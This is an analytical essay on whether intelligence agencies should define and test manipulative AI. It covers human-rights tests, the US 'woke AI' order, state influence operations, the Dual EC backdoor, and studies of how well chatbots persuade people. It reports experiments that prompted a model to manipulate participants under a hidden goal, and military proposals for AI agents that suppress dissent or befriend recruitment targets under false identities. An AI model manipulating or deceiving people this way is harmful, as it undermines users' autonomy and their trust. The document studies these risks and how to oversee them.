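Suppose GCHQ wrote a definition of manipulative AI, and developers had to comply with it before releasing a chatbot in Britain. Khan explains that the law behind a restriction must be "sufficiently clear, precise and public". A classified threshold for persuasion, modelled on the American one for hacking, would fail this test because it would not be public. A published definition might also fail if it were vague. ARTICLE 19's *HRC47 statement on disinformation*, made on behalf of 11 organisations, called repressive disinformation laws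 with vague wording "inherently incompatible" with human-rights principles.

GCHQ would find it easier to name a legitimate aim, because the treaty lists national security as one, though it doesn't list protecting voters from persuasion. Khan says banning false information isn't a legitimate aim in itself, so a government that wants to stop lies needs a further reason, such as preventing violence. The government would need at least as good a reason to stop an honest chatbot from arguing persuasively.

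Necessity would probably be the hardest condition to meet. It depends on how directly the speech causes harm, how severe and immediate that harm is, and whether a milder measure would work. An experiment in which a chatbot moves people five points on an opinion scale does not by itself show concrete harm. Milder measures than retraining the chatbot are also available, such as publishing the test results or disclosing the chatbot's funders to users. The treaty protects political speech especially strongly, so GCHQ's definition would be hardest to justify during a referendum, when the government would most want to use it.

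The test doesn't settle everything. A chatbot has no human rights, but its users' freedom of expression includes the right to receive information. Khan's report leaves out campaigns by one state aimed at another's population, which are the main reason for involving security agencies. The test also applies only to restrictions. AISI can define manipulation in a research paper without justifying the definition under Article 10, but a ministry that made the same definition a condition of release would have to justify it.

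### Why a model differs from a post

When a counter-disinformation unit flags a post, the platform decides what to do about something a person has already said. That person may notice if it is removed, others may have copied it, and everyone can argue about whether it deserved removal. But if a developer trains a chatbot to satisfy an official definition of manipulation, the definition shapes answers to questions nobody has asked yet. A voter who asks for the best case against joining the alliance gets a slightly weaker one, and has no removed post to point to.

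The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, says 60 percent of Americans get information from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Since a few companies supply most of the chatbots, an agency could reach much of the public by persuading a handful of executives.

Every developer already shapes its chatbot's answers, but developers make different choices, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. An official definition of manipulation would push all chatbots in the same direction, except open models that people can retrain themselves.

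### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has already tried to define bias in chatbots, though through the White House rather than a security agency. President Trump's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), signed on 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, describes the order as the government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

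The first principle, "truth-seeking", means models should be accurate and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

One company's image generator had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which was a real fault, and the order's demand for accuracy would cover it. The demand for neutrality is much harder to apply. If a chatbot explains the research on unconscious bias, an official could call the answer accurate or call it manipulation in favour of a dogma, and the order gives no method for choosing. A critic quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) described neutrality as "an impossible, vague standard".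 In the same article David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that "really DEI is the main one". The order's ban on manipulation was therefore general, but in practice its main target was a set of ideas associated with the president's opponents. A later president could use the same wording against different ideas.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it allows exceptions for national-security systems. Developers may build in an ideological judgment if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it, and they can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the order is probably constitutional and its principles reasonable, if "imperfectly articulated" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, 2025).

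EFF accepts that the government may buy only services that reflect its own views, but argues that it may not use its buying power to influence what everybody else can get, and that changes made for a big customer often reach ordinary users. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, makes the same point with the example of a student using ChatGPT, though it notes that the order leaves companies some leeway. Even R Street, a free-market think tank that liked most of the administration's AI plan, worries about government overreach in *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. EFF and the Brennan Center were writing within weeks of the order, before the new terms had entered any contract, so the effect on public chatbots was a prediction.

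The terms then moved into contracts. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office, required agencies to include them whenever they buy a language model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the memo's requirements in May, including to the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

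GSA handles much federal purchasing. Its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would let the government test models with its own benchmarks instead of relying on self-evaluation. A coalition led by EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that nobody has defined "unbiased", so officials could use the benchmarks to decide almost anything. A company that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system. The government would therefore define the fault, measure it, set the acceptable limit and punish the supplier.

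### What defenders can answer

Defenders of official testing can argue that a test restricts nobody's speech. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, describes its own work as "more speech, not less", and a government that published its test results could say the same. This is a good answer to the worry that testing would chill speech, as long as the tests use volunteers. It doesn't answer the objection that "manipulative" is vague, since the label would hurt a product however loosely GCHQ had defined it. The argument also fails once a product's release or a contract depends on the score.

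They can also say that covert foreign operations and fraud aren't protected debate. Britain's National Security Act 2023 already makes it a crime to interfere by spreading misleading information for a foreign power, and as Hall explains, "misleading" includes lying about who you are or what you want. Prosecutors have to prove facts about conduct, such as whom someone was working for. That deals with much of the vagueness and expansion, because an honest critic of the police isn't working for Russia even if Russian bots repost the criticism. But the approach avoids the word "manipulation", and it wouldn't cover a British company's chatbot that is very persuasive but admits to being a chatbot.

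The harm of doing nothing is the objection that civil-liberties groups should find hardest to dismiss. Freedom of opinion, unlike freedom of expression, is absolute. According to Khan, states and companies violate it when they manipulate people's thinking without their consent, and governments have a duty to stop companies from doing so. Hall cites a study in which Twitter's algorithm amplified hostile political posts that users said they would prefer not to see. A chatbot that secretly steered its users would be at least as bad, and a government that ignored it would leave their freedom of opinion unprotected.

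That is a reply to anyone who thinks the state should stay out, but it doesn't make a security agency the right body to define manipulation. Khan's criterion is whether people know about the influence and have agreed to it. An official could often judge that without deciding whether the message was fair. She also quotes the view that being open to "a wide range of influences" is part of autonomy. A government that protected voters from every persuasive chatbot would take some of that autonomy away.

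None of these answers addresses secrecy. If an agency condemns a chatbot on classified grounds, users can't tell whether the agency found a foreign operation or just a good argument for the other side. The agency's defenders would have to show that someone with access to the evidence, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, could check the finding on users' behalf.

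## Agencies that both run influence operations and judge manipulation

Some people accept that governments should test manipulative AI but don't want the job given to any agency that benefits from manipulation. They object less to officials judging speech than to officials from GCHQ or the American military doing it, because both organizations run covert influence operations. A chatbot that can persuade strangers is dangerous to the public but useful to spies, and the same agency would be weighing the danger against the usefulness.

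The argument predates chatbots. Computer scientists developed it for encryption, because the NSA both breaks codes and advises on how to make them.

### Four conflicts of interest

A security agency may have to judge a technique that it also uses. An agency that runs fake online personas has a reason not to call a chatbot's fake persona manipulative, because it would then condemn its own work or lose a tool.

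A judge may also write the standard it applies, which can cause problems even if it has no stake in the result. A teacher who writes and marks an exam may be fair, but nobody else will notice if the questions were bad.

An agency faces a different problem when it serves the government being criticised. In the referendum on the military alliance, GCHQ would work for ministers who wanted one result, and a chatbot that argued well for the other would be a nuisance to them.

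Finally, an agency may buy from the developer it tests. The NSA already has this conflict of interest over cyber tools, because it sets the American threshold for dangerous hacking ability while using Anthropic's Mythos. It would have the same conflict over persuasion if it also set the threshold for dangerous persuasive ability and the military bought persuasive chatbots.

Giving the job to a body other than a security agency would remove only some of these conflicts of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies influence on volunteers and isn't known to run influence operations, but it reports to ministers, so judging a chatbot that criticises them would still be awkward.

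### Covert influence by GCHQ

The Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group (JTRIG) was a GCHQ unit whose existence was secret until 2014, when journalists reported on it using documents that NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden had leaked. GCHQ described the unit's purpose as "using online techniques to make something happen in the real or cyber world".

In February, The Intercept (2014) published JTRIG's training slides, "The Art of Deception". JTRIG's documents described false-flag operations, in which the unit posted material and attributed it to somebody else, and blog posts written as if by victims of the person it wanted to discredit. The slides also covered the psychology of trust, obedience and compliance. In July, The Intercept (2014) described JTRIG tools for changing online poll results, inflating website page views and amplifying approved messages on YouTube.

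Some of this work was domestic. In 2011 the psychologist Mandeep Dhami wrote a report on how behavioural science could support JTRIG, and The Intercept (2015) published it. Dhami listed the UK among the places where JTRIG was running operations, and MI5 and the Metropolitan Police among its partners. One of JTRIG's aims was to monitor "domestic extremist groups such as the English Defence League". An earlier JTRIG memo mentioned advice to help Britain's negotiators on climate change, which shows how an agency can end up serving a government's ordinary policies as well as countering terrorism.

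The Intercept asked GCHQ whether it ran false-flag operations or tried to influence political discussion online. GCHQ replied that it doesn't comment on intelligence matters and that its work is "authorised, necessary and proportionate" and rigorously overseen.

Training slides and lists of tools show what a unit taught and could do, but not how often it used those methods. The documents are also now old. Some of the operations would have wide support, such as one in 2009 against a website that was exposing police informants.

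The British government's own account is newer and harder to dispute. Britain set up the National Cyber Force in 2020 with staff from GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the Ministry of Defence, including its science laboratory, Dstl. According to the force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), it contacts hostile people directly online to change their behaviour, and covertly exposes information to "a range of audiences". It may also try to sow distrust within criminal gangs and terrorist cells.

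The force calls its approach the "doctrine of cognitive effect". This can mean making adversaries doubt the data on their own screens, ideally without noticing the interference. Its leaders say this differs from the mass disinformation of hostile states because British operations are accountable, precise and calibrated. Those differences are real, but they concern the target and the amount of harm. If manipulation is influence that weakens a person's ability to reason, secretly making someone distrust accurate data is a clear case of it, even when that person is a terrorist.

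Dstl is also one of AISI's partners, but the published record does not show any intelligence officer taking part in an experiment.

### The Sinovac campaign

In spring 2020 the US military began a secret campaign to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid. It later targeted Sinovac's Covid vaccine, the first to reach the Philippines. The campaign used fake accounts to impersonate Filipinos, and Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of it. Their slogan was Tagalog for "China is the virus". In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

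A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials had objected that a health crisis was the wrong time for the operation. Their objections failed, partly because a secret order signed by the defence secretary in 2019 let commanders bypass diplomats when competing with China and Russia.

Facebook's staff easily spotted the fake accounts and complained in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading propaganda about Covid, but the campaign continued into 2021. In spring 2021 the White House's National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages, but Reuters found deceptive posts about Covid that continued into the summer.

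Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious of vaccines. So the campaign is good evidence of what the military was willing to do, but not of how well it worked.

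The Pentagon later admitted to the Philippine government that it had "made some missteps in our Covid-related messaging", according to a document quoted in The Express Tribune. Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that the admission came out when Harry Roque, a former presidential spokesman, discussed it on a podcast.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but psychological-warfare soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran this campaign. An NSA official who judged persuasive AI would have a conflict of interest through colleagues elsewhere in the department, which is weaker than a conflict over one's own work. The CIA's conflict is more direct. Reuters reports that President Trump authorised the agency in 2019 to turn Chinese opinion against the Chinese government, and that its operatives used false identities on social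 media.

American methods seem to have changed since then. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, Renée DiResta (2026) traced seven Pentagon-linked news sites that rely on paid advertising instead of large numbers of fake accounts. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views. DiResta, who had helped expose the older fake accounts in 2022, linked the sites to the Pentagon mainly through shared code and a military contractor that buys their advertisements. She adds that this evidence doesn't prove who controls the content.

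One of the sites, Entorno Diario, published for Latin American readers. DiResta recovered 553 of its articles. About 70 percent mentioned China or Chinese organisations, and none seemed to portray China's activities in the region favourably. Yet when she checked 42 of them closely, with help from two AI models, she found only one major factual error. The slant was in the choice and arrangement of facts. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a nearby hospital, because an ambulance had to take her to one further away.

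This would create a problem for a Pentagon office that had to define manipulation. Entorno Diario mostly passes if manipulation means false claims and fake identities, but fails if it includes one-sided selection of content by an undisclosed military sponsor. The narrow definition has reasonable arguments behind it, since the broad one covers a lot of ordinary political campaigning. But if the Pentagon chose the narrow one, outsiders couldn't tell whether it did so for those reasons or to protect its own websites.

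### Demand for persuasive AI

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees America's special forces, wants AI for influence operations. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technologies that SOCOM hoped to buy over the next five to seven years, including teams of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would read online discussions, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that friendly messages could cite. They would also look up people who were trying to discredit the military's messages, and write messages aimed specifically at them.

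The command also wants to rehearse its campaigns on simulated people and models of whole societies, which is close to what a persuasion tester does. A military planner would find AISI's model useful, since it predicts which reply will shift a user's opinion most. If one agency did both jobs, its testers would be producing the data its operators wanted.

The command may never get what is on its wish list. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that humans would oversee the systems and that its operations don't target the American public. William Marcellino, of the RAND Corporation, thinks the military probably needs such tools because China and Russia already run large AI campaigns. But Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, says offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, expects AI to make these campaigns "stupider,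 not more effective".

An agency's conflict of interest depends on how useful it believes persuasive AI is, and SOCOM evidently believes it is quite useful. SOCOM could therefore have a significant conflict even if Brooking is right that persuasive AI has little military value.

Spies may want persuasive AI as well. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, suggests that American agencies use AI to help recruit foreign informants. The paper is not government policy, though serving intelligence experts took part in its workshops. The AI would pick out people with access to secrets and a grievance, befriend them under a false identity, and hold hundreds of these conversations at once. It would reassure people who seemed anxious, appeal to greed in one person and ideology in another, and keep its cover story consistent.

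AISI's research agenda lists much the same abilities as dangerous. SCSP also warns that an AI might exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love with its target, and it wants an accountable human to make the final decision to recruit. But an agency that adopted SCSP's proposal would still want a chatbot with the skills that a safety tester hopes not to find.

### How a suspect algorithm became a standard

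The best precedent for a security agency corrupting a public standard is Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a pseudorandom number generator. Such generators stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers. Computers use these numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can usually break the encryption.

Dual EC uses two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, the state, that changes at each step. The generator multiplies P by the old state and takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point as the new state, s. It then multiplies Q by s and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. An outsider who sees the output normally can't work out the state.

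But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From a single output, that person can recover the point sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so that person can then predict every later number. Nobody else can tell from P and Q whether anyone knows d.

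The NSA supplied both the design and the points. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs what happened from emails and drafts that came out later. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US standards body NIST, asked Don Johnson, a colleague in industry, where the point Q had come from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public half of a key whose private half was a random number. Choosing Q a different way would have made such a number much harder to know, but Johnson said that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and that he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly.

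In 2005 a Microsoft researcher, Niels Ferguson, reported the possible back door to the committee that was drafting a parallel industry standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

A second problem emerged in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's output wasn't properly random. The obvious repair was to discard more digits at each step, which would also have closed the back door by leaving an attacker far too many missing digits to guess. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary, NIST agreed, and in June 2006 NIST published the standard with Dual EC in it.

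Ferguson and a colleague, Dan Shumow, described the back door publicly in August 2007. NIST still didn't withdraw the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, though most cryptographers assumed it had been abandoned, and a well-known library from RSA Security used it by default. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2013 Reuters report that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

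In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and conceded that the standard contained no explanation of where its default points came from. In April 2014, NIST (2014) dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence. NIST (2015) made the removal final.

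NIST also asked seven outside experts to review what had gone wrong. Their reports appear with *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. One of the seven, Edward Felten of Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door. He found that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA, partly because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Someone at NIST told the experts that the organisation had considered whether Dual EC really contained a back door, when it should have asked whether a standard should include any algorithm in which one was possible.

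People who want to keep security agencies away from AI evaluation likewise argue that a government should reject an arrangement in which an agency could be biased and nobody could tell, even without proof that the agency is biased.

The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and hold public competitions for new algorithms where it could. It wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice, and to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement hindered its work. Vint Cerf, another of the seven, wrote that the NSA must have no veto. A 1989 agreement had given the NSA something like a veto, because disputes between the two bodies could go as high as the president and nothing could proceed until they were resolved. In 2016 NIST finalised new procedures that incorporated the committee's recommendations. Access Now, a digital-rights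 group, describes a more drastic proposal by Congressman Alan Grayson to ban all spending on consultation between the NSA and NIST.

The case is directly relevant to AI because CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of NIST. A civilian body with formal authority over a decision can still let a security agency make it if the agency has all the experts.

The comparison isn't exact, however. A back door in an encryption standard gives the NSA a key that it hopes nobody else has. If the NSA approved a very persuasive chatbot, Russia could use it too, so the NSA would gain less from being lenient. NIST also depended on the NSA for its mathematics, whereas AISI has its own psychologists and a lot of its own data.

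Faults would be harder to detect in a classified test for manipulative AI, because outsiders could not study it. Outsiders found both of Dual EC's faults by studying a published standard, and NIST still took about seven years to act.

### One official and one threshold

The American order on cyber capabilities has revived the worry about combined roles. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and makes the final decision about whether a model meets it. Liu's reading is reasonable, though the order is less clear about who decides on each model. Liu wants outside assessors, arguing that nobody outside has both the position and the expertise to catch mistakes. That problem would exist even if the director had no stake in the answer.

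A separate problem arises when an agency has a stake in its own judgment, as an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an agency flags a chatbot when the expected harm to the public exceeds the harm from flagging it, which is mostly delay and a less useful product. Flagging does 40 units of harm. The chatbot has a 10 percent chance of helping a hostile campaign that would do 600 units of damage, so the expected harm is 60, and the agency flags it.

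Now suppose that developers remove the persuasive abilities of any chatbot the agency flags, and that those abilities would be worth 30 units to the agency in its own operations. If officials count that loss, the total loss from flagging rises from 40 to 70 units. They would then not flag the same chatbot, or any other with an expected harm between 40 and 70.

Other interests push the bar down. In general the agency flags a chatbot when

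H > C + V − B

where H is the expected harm, C is the cost of flagging, V is the value of the ability to the agency, and B is whatever else the agency gains by flagging. It might expect a bigger budget if it finds more threats, or the chatbot might argue well for the opposition and ministers might want it gone. If B is 50, the bar falls to 20. The agency then flags a chatbot with an expected harm of 25, even though flagging it costs the public 40. V can also change sign. If flagging a chatbot meant that only the agency could use it, the agency's own needs would become a reason to flag.

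An official could produce these results without changing the threshold. Estimating the chance of a hostile campaign at 6 percent instead of 10 would cut the expected harm to 36, below the original threshold of 40. Nobody knows the true figure, so it would be hard to show that 6 percent was wrong, and the official might sincerely believe it.

A defender of the agency could fairly say that V belongs in the sum, because if persuasive AI helps break up terrorist cells, the country loses something when a developer removes it. But V should then appear openly as a separate item, and someone other than the agency that wants the tool should estimate it.

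### Can practitioners be fair judges?

The usual reply is that the people who run influence operations know the techniques best. Someone who has spent years building false identities will probably notice things in a chatbot's behaviour that a university psychologist would miss.

The NSA's history with encryption gives this some support. Felten credits the agency with strengthening part of the Data Encryption Standard, an important cipher from the 1970s, and with improving a later algorithm. But the NSA also argued for shortening the standard's key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut. NIST therefore needed its own experts to tell the NSA's good advice from its bad advice.

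Some of the practitioners' knowledge also comes from research that civilian testers can read. JTRIG, for example, drew heavily on psychological research into topics such as obedience and conformity.

Defenders can also point out that none of these cases involves a biased test of AI persuasion. JTRIG and the Sinovac campaign show that security agencies manipulate people, which gives them a motive to judge a useful tool leniently. Liu criticises the design of the American scheme without accusing anyone of a biased decision. Dual EC comes closest, since an agency very probably corrupted a technical standard to help its own operations, but that standard concerned encryption. To show that a particular persuasion test was biased, a critic would need more direct evidence, such as an outside team repeating the test and getting a different result.

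The other reply is that an agency can separate its testers from its operators. The testers could have their own chief and budget and never rotate into operations, and the operators could have no access to a developer's model until the testers had reported. This might work, and the Pentagon's behaviour after the Sinovac campaign is mildly encouraging. According to Reuters, the Pentagon withdrew parts of the 2019 order, so commanders must again work closely with American diplomats, and it restricted messages aimed at whole populations.

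Those changes came only after six senior diplomats and a large technology company had objected, though, and the campaign went on until the White House intervened. In Britain, the National Cyber Force uses behavioural science to support the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) against skilled hackers. That seems a sensible way to fight hackers, but if the NCSC ever judged persuasive chatbots, it would have to keep its testers apart from colleagues it normally has good reason to work with.

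## Whether manipulation can be defined and measured neutrally

The easiest way for an agency to protect its own methods would be to choose a definition of manipulation that excludes them. AI developers and official bodies already use at least five definitions of manipulation or something close to it. These differ in the test they treat as decisive: whether people changed their minds, how the chatbot changed them, how much harm followed, how many people it reached, or which country was behind it.

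### Five definitions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the broadest definition. Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't. This covers both a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting and one that talks them into a fraudulent investment. AISI divides influence into persuasion, deception and relationship-seeking (encouraging users to treat the chatbot as a friend or partner). AISI can measure all three without first deciding which influence is legitimate.

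Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, define manipulation by its method. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe it as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for instance by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and openly stated goals. In their view, a manipulative attempt does some harm even if it fails.

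DeepMind isn't quite consistent about whether manipulation has to lead to a harmful choice. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), its announcement of the study, describes manipulation as tricking people "into making harmful choices". A chatbot that frightened someone into taking a medicine they needed would be manipulative according to the paper but apparently not according to the announcement.

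Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems only under strict conditions. The system must use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and the resulting decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as means, so even honest persuasion could qualify if it targeted enough people and someone judged that it distorted their behaviour or beliefs.

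The EU's diplomatic service defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that could damage political processes and is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. This definition leaves "manipulative" unexplained. Its distinctive part is the foreign actor, who may work through local proxies.

### One voter, ten points

Suppose a domestic campaign group openly runs a chatbot that argues for joining the military alliance. It tells a voter only true things but leaves out the best arguments against joining, and her support rises from 45 to 55 on a hundred-point scale.

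This is influence under AISI's definition, provided the voter wouldn't have changed her mind anyway. It is probably rational persuasion under DeepMind's, because the facts are sound and the goal is open, though an opponent of the alliance could argue that leaving out one side misrepresents the issue. Article 5 almost certainly doesn't apply, since coming to view an alliance more favorably is not a significant harm and the voter hasn't yet decided anything. The code of practice doesn't cover her either, because one voter isn't a large population. There is also no foreign actor.

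Now suppose the chatbot also makes a claim that it has reason to think is false, such as that joining would halve the defence budget. DeepMind would now call the conversation manipulation, because it treats deception as a kind of manipulation. AISI would still call it influence, but would also class it as deception. Article 5 still requires significant harm, which would be much easier to argue for a false polling date that made the voter miss the election than for a false budget figure. A tester also has to work out whether the chatbot lied or made a mistake, which is often impossible to tell from the transcript.

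DeepMind's definition of manipulation probably covers a chatbot that states only true facts but hides who is paying for it, because rational persuasion requires being open about one's goals. A foreign sponsor makes little difference by itself, since embassies openly argue for their governments' policies and few people call that manipulation. But if a foreign government hides its role as part of a coordinated campaign, the conversation is a clear case of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), even if every fact in it is true.

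| Definition | True but one-sided | Plus a deliberate false claim | Hidden domestic sponsor | Open foreign sponsor | Hidden foreign sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's "influence" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind's "manipulation" | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Article 5 | No | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | No | Only with significant harm |
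| Code of practice, one voter | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code of practice, a million voters | Arguable | Probably | Probably | Arguable | Probably |
| FIMI | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if coordinated |

The definition also affects who is qualified to apply it. Psychologists can test for influence as AISI defines it by running an experiment. DeepMind's definition requires someone to read the transcripts and label the techniques, and Article 5 requires evidence of harm that would satisfy a regulator or a court. Applying the FIMI definition requires finding out who is secretly paying, which is often a job for an intelligence agency. A government that defines manipulation by its foreign origin therefore makes it more likely that its intelligence agencies will be involved.

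It has also chosen a definition that depends on the judge's country. If the Pentagon does control Entorno Diario, the mostly accurate news site that criticised China to Latin American readers, an official in Bogotá could reasonably call the site foreign manipulation, but an official in Washington would be less likely to.

### How the tests work

Gausen lists five kinds of test, which become more realistic and more expensive as they go on.

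The easiest test to run is a refusal benchmark. Researchers send a model a fixed list of requests, such as a request for a message that frightens pensioners out of voting, and count how often it refuses. Anyone can rerun the test in an afternoon. But whoever writes the list decides which kinds of influence a model ought to refuse, and the test doesn't measure whether such a message would have worked.

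In a longer automated test, one model tries to persuade another that is playing a user, and researchers or a third model look for manipulative techniques in the conversation. Simulated users are a rather poor substitute for people. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to manipulate participants, 30 percent of its replies to real people contained a manipulative technique, compared with 65 percent of its replies to simulated ones. They think this is probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

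Testers can also hire experts to try to provoke a model's worst behaviour (red-teaming), or study logs of real conversations after its release. The logs record how the model behaves outside the laboratory, but reading them raises the privacy problem that worries civil-liberties groups.

AISI's team regards randomised trials as the best way to measure effects on people. Researchers assign volunteers at random either to talk to a chatbot or to join a control group that doesn't. Chance makes the two groups similar on average, so a gap between them afterwards is evidence of what the chatbot did:

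effect = average final opinion with the chatbot − average final opinion without it

If the chatbot group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the average effect is 8 points, but no experiment can show what a particular voter would have thought without the chatbot. AISI's definition of influence refers to what people would "otherwise" have believed, so researchers can apply it to groups with some confidence but can only guess about individuals.

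Most trials involve a single conversation, so they can miss influence that builds over time, which is a serious limitation. In AISI's month-long study of 3,500 people, those talking to relationship-seeking chatbots increasingly wanted the chatbot's company while enjoying it less. They became most attached to chatbots that sought a relationship moderately rather than strongly. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at the time but brought no lasting social or psychological benefit. Many people would call such a product manipulative, even if it never lied or changed anyone's political opinions.

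### What makes chatbots persuasive

The best evidence on effectiveness comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In its three experiments, 76,977 British participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model.

The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by about 26. Over a third of the effect remained a month later. These are large effects for a single conversation, although the participants had signed up and were paid to have it, and voters at home may be less likely to stay in one.

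Personalising the arguments added less than one point, although people often worry that chatbots will persuade by exploiting what they learn about each user. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which personalisation did help, so that question isn't settled. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and prompting the model to pack its replies with facts and evidence increased it by 27 percent over a basic prompt. Lin and colleagues, also cited by Akbulut and colleagues, likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

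The models that persuaded best were also less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the most persuasive combination, nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. A prompt that told a model to use deceptive information produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model pushed to make many claims eventually runs out of accurate ones.

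Conversations can be hard to sort into persuasion and manipulation because the same conversation can fit both descriptions. A chatbot that supplies twenty factual claims looks like DeepMind's picture of rational persuasion, but if six of the claims are wrong it looks more like deception. A judge could stress the fourteen true claims or the six errors, depending on whether they favoured the chatbot's side.

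The sixteen points are much harder to dispute. The study covered 707 issues, so an unusual choice of topic could hardly have produced the result. The accuracy figures involve more judgment, because people disagree about some facts, but other fact-checkers can check the same claims.

### Counting manipulative techniques

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure propensity and efficacy together. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants gave an initial opinion and then either had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with short written arguments. The studies compared the chatbot with the cards, and both were one-sided.

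The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could invest real money from their bonus. In the health studies, they could spend that money on a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

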